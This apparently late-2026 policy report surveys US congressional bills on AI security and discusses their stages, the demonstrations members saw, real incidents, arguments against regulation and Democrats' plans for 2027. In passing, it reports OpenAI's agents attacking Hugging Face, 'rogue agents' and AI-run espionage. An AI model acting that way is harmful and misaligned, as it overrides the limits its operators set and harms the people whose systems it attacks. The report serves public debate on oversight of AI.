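| Bill | Introduced | Last known stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
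| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | 2025 | Through the House; with Senate Homeland Security | congressdocket |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | By June 2026 | Through House Science | Roll Call |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 29 September 2025 | With Senate Commerce | U.S. Congress |
| AI LEAD Act | 2025 | No committee vote known | Reason |
| H.R. 9333 (voluntary reporting of AI flaws) | Between April and July 2026, judging by its number | Substitute text from House Science | House Science Committee |
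| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | With House Energy and Commerce and House Science | U.S. House of Representatives |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | With House Homeland Security | Broadband Breakfast |
| Warner's testing bill | 2026 | No committee vote known | Sen. Warner's office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Date unconfirmed | No committee vote known | PYMNTS |
| Sanders–Casar bill | September 2026 | No committee vote known | Common Dreams |
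| AI Cyber Defense Act (Gottheimer) | 2026 | No committee vote known | Starks |
| China FIREWALL Act | 1 October 2026 | With House Oversight | MeriTalk |
| CISA Securing AI Task Force Act | 8 October 2026 | No committee vote known | MeriTalk |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (Harrigan and Whitesides) | 22 October 2026 | With House Science | MeriTalk |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November 2026 | With House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence | MeriTalk |
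| ROOT CAUSE, AI INSIGHT, BRIDGE AI and SECURE IT Acts | 18 November 2026 | No committee vote known | Infosecurity Magazine |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Unconfirmed | Announcement on 1 October 2026; no public text | LaCasse |
| SAFE AI Act | No | Outline only | Johnson |
| Great American AI Act | No | Discussion draft; its frontier section became the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No sponsor known | Company proposal | Baker Botts |

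Congress has, however, kept the 2015 information-sharing law in force through short extensions. A longer extension could pass with the 2027 defence authorisation act. According to MeriTalk, Section 1706 of the House version would also require the government to be able to share warnings in real time, and it covers AI that defenders use strictly for cybersecurity. The Senate had not begun floor debate by early November. A vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 in July because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the president's military actions involving Iran.

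Members of both parties also want the defence bill to restrict sales of AI chips to China. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers and stop them from using such chips remotely. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions. The restrictions would address Graham's warning about Chinese laboratories with more computing power, but not accidents in American tests.

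### Whether the demonstrations changed anyone's position

There is no good evidence that a demonstration has changed a vote. Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on regulating frontier models, so demonstrations have had little opportunity to change one. The House Homeland Security Committee already had the bill on terrorists' use of generative AI in September 2025, seven months before NCITE showed members its altered models.

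Changes in what members say and propose are easier to look for. Andrew Garbarino is a useful case because he has spoken publicly about several sessions and sets his committee's agenda. In an interview with The Record, apparently from before the 2026 demonstrations, he said he wanted Congress to renew the information-sharing law and a cyber grant programme for state and local governments. He also wanted the national cyber strategy to put more emphasis on offensive operations.

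He held a hearing on the espionage campaign in December 2025, before the demonstrations, and AI became a much larger part of his work in 2026. A week after the April session, he helped open the inquiry into Chinese models. The Mythos briefing, the June hearing and the July war game followed.

His committee's legislation changed more slowly. The House Homeland Security Committee's news list (2026) shows that it approved 19 bills on 24 June, mainly on airport security, intelligence, borders and "emerging threats". Ten of its bills passed the House on 13 July. The committee's summary, *House Passes 10 Homeland Security Bills to Modernize TSA* (2026), covers similar subjects and does not mention AI. The four AI and cybersecurity bills came on 18 November, almost seven months after the April session.

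By then, OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, hackers had attacked American water systems, and the president had signed an order on AI security. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, Garbarino said the bills support the administration's work. Andy Ogles justified his by citing a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Outlook email service.

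The bills also don't closely match the demonstrations. None of the four would restrict abliterated models, the subject of the April session. Matt Van Epps attended that session and later sponsored the AI INSIGHT Act, but his bill would protect agencies' own AI agents from attack, a threat that no one is reported to have demonstrated to members. The sessions may have persuaded him that AI security was urgent without determining what he proposed.

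A committee report from September 2026 is closer to what members saw. Billy House's Newsday article, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (2026), quotes the report's warning that AI has made complex attacks easier for "unsophisticated threat actors". The warning fits NCITE's message. The Monterrey case supports it for hacking, but the laboratory trial with novices gives it little support for biological weapons. The committee report also describes how AI helps defenders. Bennie Thompson responded that the administration's 2027 budget would cut another 900 positions from CISA.

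Several of the strongest supporters of regulation had made up their minds earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor in March 2026, a month before NCITE's session, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

Other members heard the evidence and still opposed new rules, or at least wanted to wait. Eric Burlison hosted the April roundtable where colleagues worried about Mythos, but in December he still wanted to examine existing laws first. In 2025, Ernst called for a robust response to AI-run espionage. At the 2026 hearing on rogue agents, she acknowledged the fears but said the country "must continue to innovate". Her two positions are compatible, because a senator can take a threat seriously and still think regulating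 American developers is the wrong response.

Real incidents have had a clearer effect on Congress than demonstrations. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the Kill Switch Act to OpenAI's disclosure, and Office of Rep. Mike Lawler's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) did the same for a bill by Lawler, a New York Republican. In September, ten House members from both parties cited the incidents when they asked their leaders to act. But the text of the Kill Switch Act is older than the public news of the attack, so the incident probably helped the sponsors win attention for an idea they already had.

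### The reasons for not acting

#### Competition with China

Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said at Hawley's hearing that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Ernst also feared falling behind. Ruben Gallego doubted that China would tolerate rogue agents at home.

The argument is much stronger against some measures than others. A pause, or a long wait for a licence, could reduce American developers' lead. Reporting a break-in within 72 hours would slow them very little, and more staff at CISA would not slow them at all. George Whitesides, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the NIST bill, uses the lead as an argument for safety. He says every month in which China cannot steal American progress is a month "to build the safeguards this technology needs".

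The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with this argument. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip at issue. Members who oppose regulation because of China would be more consistent if they supported the chip restrictions in the defence bill.

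#### The speed of the technology and members' expertise

Burlison's objection that technology will overtake any regulation is partly persuasive against detailed technical rules, but less so against a duty to report incidents, which would still make sense if the models changed completely. Congress also caused some of the delay itself. The bipartisan letter to House leaders was dated 15 September. FedScoop reported that Johnson cancelled votes that Thursday, so the recess for the elections began a day early.

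If most members understand AI as poorly as Garbarino thinks, they may hesitate to vote on a technical bill. But some members know the subject. In the previous Congress, Obernolte and Ted Lieu led a 24-member House task force on AI. In April 2026 they introduced a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. Seven months later, no committee had held a markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on it.

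In November, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. It plans to assess the causes of incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. That could make expertise easier to find in an emergency, but a caucus cannot put a bill on a committee's agenda.

#### State laws

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act disagree over state laws. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Lori Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

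Developers prefer one set of rules to 50, and a single federal standard would also be easier for a small agency to enforce. But Congress might set a low standard and take years to raise it, while states that want stricter rules could do nothing. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones if the standard is reasonable, but he rejects a federal ceiling. According to Broadband Breakfast, he has asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states. The threat of state rules may become more persuasive, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. A federal minimum would give companies less reason to support a bill, because they would still face different rules in different states.

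#### The White House accord and task force

The administration prefers voluntary commitments. President Trump's June order lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. In August Trump said that members of Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". On 29 September AI executives signed a White House accord that calls for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

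At Hawley's hearing the next day, Andy Kim responded that Congress needed more than voluntary promises to ensure they were not "empty declarations". The accord may have slightly more legal force than he suggested, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices. But that would depend on what each company had promised and on whether the FTC chose to bring a case. Gottheimer, who wants mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

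Clayton's task force has begun to discuss some of the same problems as Congress. At a November meeting, its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, reported progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The administration has not announced mandatory reporting. Members of Congress who would rather wait for the task force can cite this work, but a voluntary standard would not make a company report an incident it wanted to keep quiet.

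### What Democrats plan for January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026), an Associated Press story. As of the count at the start of December, they held at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is a weak mandate for any particular security bill, since data centres also raise concerns about electricity and land.

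Johnson reported that at the December hearing, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies. Their plans include examining how companies test models that can hack and how they disclose safety incidents. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both chambers.

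Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse. If he fails, he will be in a stronger position afterwards, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

New laws will still be hard to pass. Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) expects little legislation to become law because Trump has vowed to use his veto. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Proposals that already have Republican sponsors, such as the ROOT CAUSE Act, therefore have better prospects than a pause on development.

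Subpoenas do not need the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs in the House will be able to subpoena Altman to testify and OpenAI to hand over the records that Hawley requested.
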